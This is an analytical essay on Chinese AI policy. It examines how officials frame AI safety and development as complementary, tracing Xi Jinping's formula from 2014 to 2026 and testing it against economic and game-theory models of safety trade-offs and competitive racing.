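# Safety and Development in Chinese AI Policy: Are They Treated as Complementary?

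## The words, the institutions and the origins of the doctrine

Chinese leaders hold that developing artificial intelligence and keeping it safe are goals that support each other, and that the state should therefore plan for both at once and advance them in step. Xi Jinping applied the same idea to nuclear power, the internet and the national economy before officials wrote it into documents on AI.

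Chinese scholarship is of limited help in judging whether safety and development are complementary, or in learning what officials do when they aren't. Shangguan Jiurui observes in *Historical Experience of the Communist Party of China* that much of the existing research takes the unity of development and security as its premise. Outside observers are less sure of that unity. In Arcesati and Creemers's *Chinese Assessments of AI* (2024), a pair of commentaries on translated Chinese documents, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies called the relationship between the two goals "at once reinforcing and competing". Deciding between these views has to start with the vocabulary, because the key Chinese word has more than one English meaning.

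### One word for safety and security

The official formula is 统筹发展和安全, "coordinating development and security". A close variant is 发展和安全并重, "equal emphasis on development and security". Both contain the noun *anquan* (安全), which covers both "safety" and "security" in English. Safety is the absence of accidents and harm, while security is protection against somebody, such as a thief, a foreign army or, for a ruling party, its opponents. Chinese officials who use *anquan* do not have to say which they mean.

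A translator working into English has to choose between "safety" and "security" for *anquan*. In March 2014 Xi spoke at the Nuclear Security Summit in The Hague, and China Daily printed the Chinese text, *在荷兰海牙核安全峰会上的讲话* (2014), with an English version. In one sentence the translators used "safety" in "nuclear safety" and "security" in "security risks". In the next, they translated "*anquan* first" as a principle of making safety the top priority. This causes little confusion with nuclear power, because readers know that a reactor can melt down and that a terrorist can steal plutonium.

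In AI policy, context gives less help in deciding whether *anquan* means "safety" or "security". In *全球人工智能治理倡议* (the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs first used *anquan* for relations between states, saying it should be common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable. One paragraph later, the ministry used it for a property of the technology, alongside reliability, controllability and fairness. In July 2024, the Party's Central Committee adopted a decision that included the goal of a supervision and regulation system for AI *anquan*. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, translate the word there as "safety" but point out that the Committee never specified the risks. It placed the goal near pandemics and cybersecurity, and the official explanation referred to jobs,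 privacy and the norms of international relations. English readers will associate "AI safety" with loss of control, in which an AI system acts against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop it, and "AI security" with hackers and censors. The Chinese wording allows either reading. When the choice matters, Singer and colleagues sometimes use the awkward but accurate term "safety/security".

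The verb causes a smaller problem of the same kind. *Tongchou* (统筹) means to plan several things as one whole. Official translators once rendered it as "a holistic approach to", according to the Center for Strategic Translation's *A Deep Study in Implementing Xi Jinping Thought*, an annotated translation by an American group that specialises in Party documents. The official news agency later used "ensure both" in Xinhua's *CPC unveils proposals for formulating 14th five-year plan, long-range goals* (2020). This is a stronger promise than the Chinese because it suggests that neither goal will be reduced, while *tongchou* allows one to be trimmed to fit the other.

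### The bodies that interpret the formula

No single agency controls what the formula means, and officials tend to interpret it according to their agency's role. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content and public AI services, wants AI systems to show the public nothing politically harmful. Arcesati traces the CAC's programme for controlling companies' algorithms to guidelines from 2021. She describes the duties of generative AI companies as cumbersome and notes that they are becoming detailed technical standards. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, does much of the drafting and wants requirements precise enough for a tester to check. It also produced China's AI safety governance frameworks.

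The planning and industry bodies care more about growth. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) prepares the five-year plans and steers investment, and it wants AI used as widely as possible across the economy. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) wants strong domestic producers. Its research academy published a white paper on AI-generated content that Arcesati describes as techno-optimist, covering applications first and risks only afterwards. The Ministry of Science and Technology wants research breakthroughs, and a vice minister, Wu Zhaohui, has spoken of a new industrial revolution through the merging of human and machine intelligence. But the ministry also took up AI ethics early, so its concerns are not limited to growth.

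The Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence agency, wants the security services to have a say in economic decisions that planners used to make without them. The history below covers how the formula helped it gain that say.

These are tendencies inferred from each body's work and publications, and the divisions between them are unclear. After dozens of interviews, Singer and colleagues could not establish which department had backed China's counterpart to the foreign AI safety institutes. They thought it might have been the NDRC, because it had recently taken a larger role in AI governance.

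### How much weight a document carries

The formula appears in speeches, laws, regulations, technical papers and magazine essays. A reader who treats them all alike will badly misjudge Chinese policy by reading too much into some and too little into others.

| Document | Who issues it | Legal force | What a reader can learn from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's speech | Xi, or the premier | None | The wording and priorities that officials are expected to follow |
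| Law | The national legislature or its standing committee | Binding on everyone | What the state has settled for years ahead |
| Departmental rule | The CAC or a ministry, often several together | Binding, but subordinate to laws | What regulators enforce now |
| Technical framework or standard | TC260 and similar committees | Mostly voluntary, unless a rule makes it a condition | How testers will measure compliance |
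| Party journal or newspaper essay | An official or scholar, with the editors' approval | None | Which views the leadership tolerates or promotes, depending on the author |

In Chinese policy, a text without legal force can carry more political weight than a binding rule. The CAC can use a rule, but not a speech by Xi, to close a service. Its officials would still not knowingly write a rule that contradicted the speech. The Center for Strategic Translation counts the decisions of a plenum, a full meeting of the Central Committee, among the most authoritative documents in Chinese policy, because the leadership uses each one to condense the guidance issued since the last plenum into a single baseline directive for the Party.

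China has no general AI law, but its revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, covers both support for basic AI research and ethics rules, risk monitoring and safety oversight. In People's Daily's *Legal tools essential for AI regulation*, Zhang Yi, a member of the country's top political advisory body, said that existing AI rules are scattered and lack coordinated oversight, and argued for a dedicated law. For now, the doctrine appears in AI policy mostly in top-level speeches and plenum decisions and in lower-level departmental rules and standards, with little in statute.

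### The formula before AI, 2014 to 2022

When Xi took over the Party in 2012, it had put growth first for decades. Deng Xiaoping had told officials in 1992 that development is the "fixed principle", and his successor Jiang Zemin made the phrase part of the Party's official ideology. Early in 2014, Xi began to put security alongside development.

On 27 February he addressed a new Party leading group for cyberspace, in remarks officially translated as *Build China into a Cyberpower* (2021). He said that cybersecurity and the spread of information technology matter to China as wings matter to a bird, and that security and development should "proceed in tandem and stimulate each other". In the English version he also asks officials to "balance" the two, but nothing else in the passage suggests a trade-off. He argued that the country could not protect national security without cybersecurity or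 modernise without information technology, so it needed more of both.

Four weeks later, in The Hague, Xi asked countries to place "equal emphasis" on development and security and, in the same sentence, to develop nuclear energy "on the premise of security" (*Statement by H.E. Xi Jinping*, 2014, the foreign ministry's English text). Equal emphasis ranks neither goal above the other, while a premise has to be met first. Xi then resolved the ambiguity by calling safety the top priority. He said governments and power companies had to understand that nuclear development at the expense of security could neither last nor count as real development. He was speaking three years after the Fukushima disaster and referred to recent nuclear accidents as an alarm bell for everyone.

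The third speech, on 15 April 2014, opened the first meeting of the National Security Commission, and its main points appeared in English as *A Holistic View of National Security* (2021). Xi told the commission that development is the foundation of security and that security is a precondition for development. He listed eleven fields of security, including the military, the economy, culture, ecology and natural resources, and described political security as the "fundamental task". In Chinese usage, political security means protecting Party rule, state institutions and official ideology. "Security" in the formula therefore included the Party's hold on power almost from the start, long before anyone applied the formula to chatbots.

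The fullest early statement is Xi's speech of 19 April 2016 to internet entrepreneurs, experts and officials. The Chinese text, *在网络安全和信息化工作座谈会上的讲话*, describes cybersecurity and informatisation as 相辅相成, "mutually complementary", the term that gives this subject its name. Xi added that security is the precondition of development, development is the guarantee of security, and the two must progress in step. Party leaders still recite this wording, which differs slightly from the 2014 version, where development was security's "foundation" rather than its "guarantee".

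In the English translation of *Speech at the Work Conference for Cybersecurity and Informatization*, Xi (2016) went beyond the slogan and partly departed from it. He called dependence on foreign core technology China's greatest hidden danger, which makes falling behind a security problem in itself. He warned against pursuing absolute security regardless of cost, because doing so burdens a country heavily and may lead it to neglect other important things. He also told regulators to avoid the old pattern in which loose rules bring chaos and tight ones kill business. The speech therefore holds that security makes development possible, that development makes security possible, and that a sensible government limits the burden of security. The last point differs greatly from his earlier rule for the nuclear industry, which put safety first without a similar warning about cost.

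Economic planners took years to adopt this language. The Center for Strategic Translation, drawing on research by the China analyst Howard Wang, traces the exact phrase 统筹发展和安全 to a foreign affairs conference in 2014. For several years afterwards it appeared only in security documents and in the security chapters of broader ones. The drafters of the 13th Five-Year Plan, from 2016, still called development the Party's "first priority", and Xi returned to growth-centred slogans in several major speeches. The Center's editors argue that officials in Leninist parties often fight over policy by fighting over slogans, and that the slow spread of this one may mark the limits of Xi's power in his first term. They offer this only as a possibility, because the deliberations are secret and they have only published texts to go on. They also attribute the later change to slower growth, faltering projects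 abroad and a trade war with the United States, which made many officials doubt that trade and investment would solve everything.

The change came at the plenum of October 2020. On the 29th, according to the Marxism Research Network, Xi told the Central Committee to hold firmly to the "bottom line" of secure development. Five days later Xinhua published the Committee's proposals for the 14th Five-Year Plan, which included a promise to "ensure both development and security". According to China Daily's *Xi's explanatory speech on CPC proposals for 14th Five-Year Plan*, Xi also asked officials to handle the relationship between the two goals properly to deal with systemic risks that might hinder modernisation. The finished plan of 2021 was the first five-year plan to have a separate section on the formula.

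On 31 December 2020 Chen Wenqing, then minister of state security, published an essay on the formula in the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper. He reaffirmed that development is the Party's top priority but also wrote that neither development nor security may take priority at the other's expense. Read literally, those statements conflict. Chen reconciled them by treating development and security as parts of one whole, like the wheels of a cart or the wings of a bird. The Center's editors see self-interest in this argument, because if security is part of development, security officials should have a role in development planning. Their reading is plausible, since Chen did ask for security work to be incorporated into the various sectors of national development.

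On a second reading, the security services have less influence. In early 2022 Party committees across China received a 150-page manual on national security, with a chapter on the formula, which the Party's propaganda department had written with the staff of the National Security Commission. In the Center for Strategic Translation's *Uphold the Integration of Development and Security*, the editors suppose that the idea needed a whole chapter because so many officials, having spent their careers under pressure to deliver GDP growth, were struggling to apply it. Much of the chapter recasts existing economic policy as a security matter, presenting lower inequality as a way to prevent political polarisation and lower pollution as a way to prevent public discontent. The editors cannot tell whether these are the real reasons for the policies or a convenient way to push a reluctant bureaucracy into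 costly reforms. They find the argument for technological self-reliance more convincing, because foreign governments do have "strangleholds" on Chinese supply chains.

Both readings can be right, and either way the formula had become very flexible by the time generative AI arrived. Officials could invoke it for clean air, semiconductor factories or the secret police, so an outsider can predict little from its use alone.

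### The formula in AI policy

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the country's first national AI strategy in July 2017, before planners adopted the doctrine. Ren (2025), in *China's Approach to AI Development and Governance*, summarises the three steps of this "new generation" AI development plan: an internationally advanced level by 2020, major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025, and a place among the world's main centres of AI innovation by 2030. The plan was mainly about catching up, although the State Council also asked for AI that would remain safe, reliable and controllable. Ethical norms followed in September 2021. They include a call, noted by Singer and colleagues and often repeated since, to "ensure that AI is always under human control".

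"Equal emphasis" entered AI policy in 2023. In July, the CAC and other agencies put it into the final version of their generative AI rules, which was less restrictive than the earlier draft. Singer and colleagues connect the softening with the leadership's wish to revive growth after the COVID-19 lockdowns. The phrase favoured development in this case because the regulator had first emphasised control, so giving the two equal emphasis meant loosening the rules.

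In October 2023 China launched the Global AI Governance Initiative, its main statement on how countries should govern AI together. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs made equal emphasis on development and security one of the opening principles. For safety, the initiative proposed testing and assessment by level of risk, audits and traceability, more explainable systems, and research into using AI against AI's own risks. It also said developers should always keep AI under human control. For development, it asserted that all countries, whatever their size or social system, have an equal right to develop and use AI, and it opposed exclusive blocs, technological monopolies, and the malicious cutting of AI supply chains. The initiative did not name the United States, but the reference was clear, because the United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China a year earlier. China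 thus uses the principle of equal emphasis to urge caution on its own developers and, in diplomacy, to argue that safety does not justify other governments holding it back.

The pairing then became part of an organisation's name. After Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes in November 2023, a group of well-connected Chinese experts, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao, the policy scholar Xue Lan and the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, wanted a Chinese counterpart. It appeared in February 2025, on the margins of the AI summit in Paris, as the China AI Safety and Development Association. Its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, translates as the China AI *Development and Safety* Research *Network*. Singer and colleagues see the name as building on the equal-emphasis principle, and suggest that safety may come first in English to impress foreign audiences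 and development first in Chinese to satisfy domestic ones.

Word order is weak evidence, and Singer and colleagues offer the point only as a possibility, but other details fit it. In June 2024 Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network", with no mention of development in the name. By September a slide in one of his speeches at the United Nations mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", though the two may have been separate projects. The association's members also include an industrial development centre under MIIT with little background in AI, and Singer and colleagues wonder whether it is there to represent development among so many safety researchers. As of mid-2025 the association seemed to have no dedicated staff or budget, and its main function was to represent China in talks with foreign institutes. It was not set up to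 test Chinese models before release. Its lack of power over anyone may have made it easier to accept in Beijing, as may the joining of the two goals in its name.

Two months after the launch in Paris, the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body of about two dozen people, held a study session on AI. Its official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Opening the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, Premier Li Qiang said that finding a balance between development and security "urgently requires further consensus from the entire society" (AFP, *China says balance between AI development, security 'urgently requires consensus'*, 2025). A single word in a news agency's translation is thin evidence, and Xi's translators had used "balance" in 2014 for something close to its opposite.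 But Li spoke of a balance that people had yet to find and agree on, which they would not need to do if each goal always advanced the other.

In October 2025 the Central Committee returned to the standard wording and made coordinating development and security a principle for the whole of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030). China Daily's *Plan to ensure both development and security* (2025) reports the accompanying explanation that security is the prerequisite for development and development is the guarantee for security, which is Xi's sentence of April 2016 almost unchanged. Sinocism's *Enhancing National Security Capabilities to Escort High Quality Development*, an essay in official style available in Chinese and English, says high-level security is to "escort" high-quality development. For AI, the Committee recommended better laws, policies, standards and ethical norms.

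Xi opened the Shanghai conference on 17 July 2026, a role the premier had filled the year before. In his speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI Governance*, Xi (2026) made four points. The first was openness and innovation, and the second was making AI "secure and controllable". He said governments should build laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and should ensure that AI "is always under human control". Near the end, he called for constantly refining measures to prevent loss of control. He also urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and placing one country's security above that of others. He said that China was working domestically to ensure that "this fine steed of AI gallops with both speed and stability".

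Human control had already appeared in the ethical norms of 2021 and the 2023 initiative, and monitoring, warning and emergency response came from the Politburo session of April 2025. The explicit reference to loss of control is new. The foreign ministry had not used the term in 2023, and officials who worry about that danger can now quote Xi on it. The speech does not use the words "equal emphasis", but this is weak evidence of a demotion, because the five-year principle was nine months old and still in force, and the image of a horse that is both fast and steady expresses the same idea. The translators had also become more cautious with *anquan*. In several places they wrote "safety and security" or "safe, secure and controllable", where earlier translators had chosen either "safety" or "security".

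The line about overstretching national security also had a precedent in 2023, when the foreign ministry complained of blocs and broken supply chains. Xi now made a related complaint in terms of security. He objects to other governments using a broad concept of security to restrict China's access to technology. He can hardly object to a broad concept as such, because he listed eleven fields of national security in 2014, and the manual of 2022 told officials to weave national security into all aspects of the work of Party and state. Nothing in the same speech limits how widely China can define its own security.

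In The Hague, Xi told governments to put safety first when it conflicts with developing nuclear power, and said that development at the expense of safety is no real development. Neither he nor the foreign ministry repeated these points in the texts on AI. The nearest equivalent is a clause in the 2023 initiative that makes social *anquan* and respect for people's rights and interests a premise of AI development, but "social *anquan*" is vague enough to mean public order. In this respect AI policy looks more like the internet policy of 2016, which warned about the cost of absolute security, than like nuclear policy. That is perhaps natural, since the internet regulator later became the main AI regulator. Without a stated priority, an official at the CAC and an official at the NDRC can both quote the formula in good faith while disagreeing about whether to hold back a particular model.

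## Four things "complementary" can mean

Officials can read the formula so differently partly because 相辅相成, the word Xi used for "complementary" in 2016, does not specify how the two goals help each other. Chinese officials and scholars have explained this in four ways, sometimes using two of them in one paragraph.

### The four claims

The *precondition claim* is that safety makes development possible. Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier, made this claim at Davos in January 2025, saying that a driver on an expressway who is not sure the brake works would not feel safe stepping on the gas (Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai, 2025). In this analogy, the brake gives the driver the confidence to use more of the engine's power, though it doesn't add to that power.

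The *capacity claim* is the reverse, that development makes safety possible and falling behind is therefore a danger. In *推进全球人工智能安全治理的中国方案及战略实践* (2025), Liu Shiqiang and Xu Huiyuan, of the School of Marxism at Southwestern University of Finance and Economics, list China's contributions to global AI safety governance. Accelerating China's own AI development comes first, before a governance framework and international cooperation. Lu Chuanying of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies argues in *人工智能：一项战略性技术的应用及治理* that great powers must stay in the leading group in technology, and that AI's dangers are no reason to halt its development.

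The capacity claim could be true in at least two ways. A laboratory with strong models can study how strong models fail, and a state with its own chips and models is harder to coerce. Rogier Creemers was referring to the second when he wrote, in Arcesati and Creemers, that China must catch up in advanced technology to protect its autonomy and national security. Both count as *anquan*, although a country could become much harder to coerce without learning anything about how to control its models.

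The *joint-progress claim* is that the same technical work can make a model both safer and more capable. Officials rarely say this outright. Yao, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, comes close in *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China* (2025) by recommending that security be considered from the earliest stages of research and design. Building safety in early may well take less effort than adding it late, but Yao does not say that it makes a model more capable. Under the Shanghai AI Laboratory's AI-45° Law, safety and capability should rise at the same rate over the long run, which would be much easier to achieve if the joint-progress claim were true.

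The *balance claim* is that safety and development can conflict and have to be weighed against each other. Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* (2025) reports that Li Qiang made this claim in his Shanghai speech of July 2025, warning that AI development must be weighed against security risks. Yao says that risks can spiral if innovation outruns governance, and that improper governance can stifle innovation. This is not a dissenting view in China. Jiang (2026), in *AI Governance Pursues Balanced Development and Security*, calls the balance a common pursuit of all countries.

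Under the precondition, capacity and joint-progress claims, the two goals help each other, whereas under the balance claim a government may have to give up some of one to get more of the other. All four claims can be true because they can apply at different levels of safety. For example, a car's first brake makes it usable, but a fifth mostly adds weight. Ding made two of the claims in a single answer in Davos, saying that China wants to strike "the right balance" between development and security shortly before describing the brake. Without the remark about balance, the brake comparison would suggest that Ding denied any conflict between the goals. *Chinese vice premier calls for responsible AI global governance* (Cao, 2025) reports both the brake and the need to balance safety with progress.

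The official formula suggests that safety and development can conflict. If pursuing either goal always advanced the other, officials would not need to "coordinate" them. Ministries may need coordination even when their goals agree, since an industry ministry may neglect safety work that mainly benefits others. This may explain part of the formula's appeal in Beijing, but it does not explain Xi's 2016 warning against absolute security, which makes sense only if extra security can, at some point, hinder other goals.

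### Complements in value and trade-offs in production

Economists define "complement" precisely, which helps to separate these claims. Let C be the capability of an AI system, S its safety, and V its value to its users or to the country. Capability and safety are complements in value if more of one makes an extra unit of the other worth more, meaning that the cross-derivative ∂²V/∂C∂S is positive. This is plausible for AI, since extra safety matters more in a system that runs a power grid than in one that suggests recipes.

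Two goods with a positive cross-derivative can still compete for the same inputs. Left and right shoes are almost perfect complements, but a shoemaker with a fixed amount of leather who cuts more left shoes has less leather for right ones.

Suppose a developer has ten units of effort to split between capability (C) and safety (S), and the value of the result is C times S. Eight units on capability and two on safety give a value of 16, seven and three give 21, and five and five give 25. Moving from the first split to the even one raises value by more than half, even though capability falls from 8 to 5. Moving one more unit to safety lowers value to 24. A planner who cares about value would therefore choose the even split, but a developer whose investors or superiors look only at capability, perhaps through its position on a leaderboard, loses with every unit it moves to safety.

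The multiplication also implies a strict form of the precondition claim, because a system with no safety is worth nothing, however capable it is. So the precondition claim can be true even when a developer has good private reasons to neglect safety.

Better measurement could bring the developer's reward closer to the planner's. Dong argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that replicable third-party tests turn safety spending from a compliance cost of doubtful value into an investment. Customers will not pay much for safety they cannot check. In the illustration, the developer would still have ten units of effort, but tests would give it a reason to put more of them into safety.

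The joint-progress claim is about production. To add it to the example, suppose each unit of safety work also yields *a* units of capability. Capability is then (10 − S) + aS, which simplifies to C = 10 − (1 − a)S.

| Units of safety work | If a = 0 | If a = 0.5 | If a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C = 10, value 0 | C = 10, value 0 | C = 10, value 0 |
| 2 | C = 8, value 16 | C = 9, value 18 | C = 10, value 20 |
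| 4 | C = 6, value 24 | C = 8, value 32 | C = 10, value 40 |
| 5 | C = 5, value 25 | C = 7.5, value 37.5 | C = 10, value 50 |

With four units of safety work, capability is 6 if *a* is 0 and 8 if *a* is 0.5. The spillover halves the safety tax (the capability a model loses when its developer makes it safer) from four units to two. The trade-off disappears only when *a* reaches 1. At 0.9, each unit of safety work still lowers capability by a tenth of a unit, so a developer judged on capability alone would choose to do none.

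This requires strong evidence. A researcher who finds that a safety method also improves a model's reasoning has shown that *a* is above zero. To show that there is no tradeoff, the researcher would have to find that devoting the same effort purely to capability would not have produced a larger gain.

*Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, from the American AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes a similar distinction. Better safety technology pushes out the frontier of available combinations of safety and usefulness, so developers give up less usefulness for a given level of safety. A developer that only becomes more cautious moves along the existing frontier, gaining safety by giving up usefulness at the existing rate. Many Chinese statements about advancing safety and development together could describe either change.

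### What competition does to the trade-off

Competition matters because it pushes developers towards being judged on capability alone. Researchers have modelled this for more than a decade, but most assume that safety slows developers down, so their results cannot show that it does. In *To regulate or not* (2019), safe developers give up some of their payoff and move at a speed of 1, while unsafe ones give up nothing and move faster. In a two-company game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a safe move advances a company by 1.0 and an unsafe one by 1.5. Over the game's expected nine rounds, a company that always chose the unsafe move would cover 13.5 units, compared with 9 for one that always chose the safe move. These models can still show how rivals respond if the trade-off exists.

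Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, leave the severity of the trade-off open. Their developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Performance decides who is likely to win, and a disaster costs everyone. A developer's safety, measured as the odds that it does not cause a disaster, is

s = A × X^α × p^(−θ)

where X is the computing power it spends on safety, p is the performance of its system, A is a constant, and α measures how well safety responds to spending. The important term is θ. If it is positive, a stronger system is harder to make safe. If it is negative, a stronger system is easier to make safe, which is a technical version of the capacity claim. Jensen and colleagues suggest that θ might be low or negative where the market rewards only safe products, as with self-driving cars. They consider a significant trade-off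 the more likely case.

The same equation raises a problem for the instruction to advance safety and development in step. If a developer multiplies both budgets by the same number, safety improves only if α is greater than θβ, where β measures how well performance responds to spending. With α and β both at 0.5 and θ at 2, quadrupling both budgets would halve the odds of avoiding a disaster. Equal growth in spending therefore doesn't guarantee equal progress, and a government that wants both to advance in step might have to let safety budgets grow much faster.

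Jensen and colleagues also find that, among identical developers, a higher price of computing power makes a safe outcome more likely only if θ exceeds α/β. A large enough subsidy to one developer can make disaster very unlikely, since that developer can then win without neglecting safety. A smaller subsidy can make disaster more likely by making the race closer.

The number of competitors and their hostility matter too. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) gave each team a score equal to its capability minus its safety precautions. The team with the highest score wins, and its lack of precautions determines the chance of disaster. Suppose capability and precautions both range from 0 to 1, nobody knows anyone's capability, and each team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. Their formula gives a 50 per cent chance of disaster with two teams and 80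 per cent with five. If the teams are half as hostile, the figures fall to zero and 60 per cent. The numbers depend on a very simple scoring rule, but they show that hostility between rivals can greatly affect the danger.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result about the number of firms from a different starting point. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between safety and speed, which improves the chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI). When the same resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts more into speed. Above a critical number of firms, each keeps racing even though it expects to lose from AGI on average. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took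 part, so it may as well try to win. Extra resources increase the risk in a crowded market but can reduce it when there are few firms, which gives some support to a conditional capacity claim.

Safety may depend on time as well as money. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories that choose how much computing power to devote to capability while safety knowledge accumulates month by month. If they race, they pass through a period of very rapid AI progress in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A research spending rule common to all three stretches the period to 69 months and cuts the chance to 4.1 per cent. If they keep racing but each raises the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance falls only to 53.6 per cent.

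Gan took the main inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so these figures are not forecasts. The gap between the two policies still deserves attention because a state can demand much more safety work and leave most of the danger in place if it does nothing about speed. The result depends on safety researchers learning during the extra months. Gan notes that slower development can add to the risk if they learn nothing and dangerous systems stay in use.

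*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) contains a fairly literal counterpart to Xi's phrase about two goals progressing in step. In its model, a safety threshold rises at a fixed speed, and two firms choose how fast to develop. They are safe at or below the threshold and share a risk of disaster above it. "Pacing" means developing in step with the threshold, and "racing" means developing as fast as possible.

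The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is. Fudenberg and Koh measure this danger by an "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as valuable as it is under the actual, changing risk. In one of their examples, safety advances at half the firms' top speed, and a firm gains twice as much from its own progress as it loses from equal progress by its rival. If the effective hazard is below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone, but permanent pacing is not. Above 1, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not. Between those values, either can be an equilibrium, and a firm that would prefer mutual pacing may still race because it expects its rival to.

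Pacing is also harder to sustain when firms can hide new models before deployment, since a firm that cheats can build a larger lead. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing rivals' capabilities increases danger, which seems to conflict with this, but the teams in their model choose once and cannot react. AI companies release models repeatedly and watch one another closely, so Fudenberg and Koh's result seems to fit them better.

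*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) adds some evidence from human participants to the evidence from mathematical models. Participants responded to their opponent's previous move, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. A laboratory game differs greatly from a national AI programme, but if officials in a lagging country felt the same pressure, the capacity claim would give them a respectable reason to give in to it.

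### Three cases

The precondition claim describes a railway that fits better brakes and then raises its speed limit well. The joint-progress claim does not, because the brakes add no power to the engine. The capacity claim applies only loosely, in that a faster line may earn the money for better signals. The balance claim applies to little besides the cost and weight of the brakes.

A precondition claim can be correct about how safety helps development even if no one ends up safer. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes this as risk compensation, in which developers respond to a safety breakthrough by building riskier systems, and competition can erase the whole benefit. Ding's driver could likewise use a reliable brake to go faster at the same level of risk. Safety gains do reduce risk when developers already operate at a limit where more performance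 is prohibitively expensive, or when the gains are large enough to bring them to that limit.

Suppose a company has a model ready and its testers want three more months. The balance claim applies during those months, because users don't get the model and rivals may gain ground. The precondition claim may apply instead over several years. Lu warns that badly handled safety problems reduce confidence in AI development, and an accident could hurt the company more than the delay. If the tests expose faults whose repair also improves the product, the company makes some joint progress. Someone who thinks falling behind is dangerous can cite the capacity claim against the testers, as a reason to launch now.

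Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model a similar choice. Two firms can launch immediately or test first, and an early launch wins market share. If testing is perfect and an untested launch loses money on average, firms maximising their joint profit would both test first, but competing firms may both launch immediately. If tests are poor and the two systems share the same flaws, each firm may instead hold back too long so that the other takes the risk and reveals whether the technology is safe. Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product after one period. That is reasonable for an online service but much less so for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot recall its copies.

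The hardest case is a model that is too dangerous to release and that nobody knows how to make safe without ruining it, such as one that can help an amateur make a biological weapon. Under the balance claim, development has to give way because the danger outweighs the benefit. A supporter of the precondition claim can reach the same decision by saying, as Xi did of nuclear power in 2014, that development at the expense of safety is not real development. This settles the conflict only by definition, because the company still loses its product. The joint-progress claim does not help until somebody invents a way to make the model safe. Under the capacity claim, the company might keep the model for research into defences, or build a stronger one before a rival does.

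Even if the company withholds the model, it is unclear whether the danger comes from deploying the technology or from developing it. In one version of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a new model creates risk only once the firm deploys it. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the risk comes from development, and firms can remove future risk only by stopping. A government that accepts the first account can let the company keep training stronger models in private, but if the second is right, it would have to halt the training.

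## The argument that safety makes development possible

Ding Xuexiang made the precondition claim with an image, the brake that lets a driver go faster. In Dazhong News' *AI向前，安全必须先行* (2026), a commentary on a national cybersecurity forum, two journalists turned it into a slogan: security is not a limit on innovation but its precondition. The slogan is too general to test, but the argument behind it has three premises that evidence can support or undermine:

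1. People and organisations adopt AI that they trust, and they trust AI that is safe.
2. Accidents provoke public backlash and government clampdowns.
3. Clear rules give companies the confidence to invest.

If all three are true, safety speeds up development over time, even when it delays a particular product.

### The people who make the argument

Wu Jiangxing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, gave the fullest account of the trust premise in a January 2026 talk, reported in *生成式AI加速演进,新挑战怎么防* (Ma, 2026). Wu described competition in AI as an endurance race with a blurred finish line. He expects the country that spreads AI most efficiently through its economy to win, whoever makes the breakthroughs. He said a "security trust barrier" stands in the way of that spread. Ordinary users want to know how safe AI is before they dare to use it. Power companies, banks and government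 offices also want to know how much damage a mistake could do and who would be liable. Regulators need a way to measure safety before they can supervise it.

Qi Xiangdong, chairman of the security company Qi-Anxin, wrote in March 2026 that AI cannot move forward without security. He was thinking mainly of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks for a user, and predicted that they would develop faster and faster once their security problems were solved. In August Qi extended the argument to exports, saying that Chinese AI companies need secure models to comply with foreign rules and win trust abroad.

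Chinese writers tend to imply, rather than state, that accidents would provoke a backlash. Yao fears that risks could spiral but does not say how the public or the government would react. Lu Wei, vice-chairman of the Cyber Security Association of China, told a forum in November 2025 that high-level security "does not constrain innovation" but "safeguards it" (reported in Li (2025), *Governance, tech key to healthy AI*). He reasoned that AI's risks become more complex as it moves into the physical world.

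Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, calls a sound legal framework a "safety valve" for AI's healthy development, according to People's Daily. Because a safety valve opens only when pressure becomes dangerous, the comparison suggests that the law would place very little burden on well-behaved companies, but Zhou has not shown this.

Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences had made the general argument in June 2023, when he wrote that controlling AI's risks was meant to ensure its steady and healthy development, not to hinder it. He was defending two recent international statements, one of which called for a pause in giant AI experiments. On his account, even a pause could serve development, so he took the claim that safety is a precondition for development much further than Lu or Qi did.

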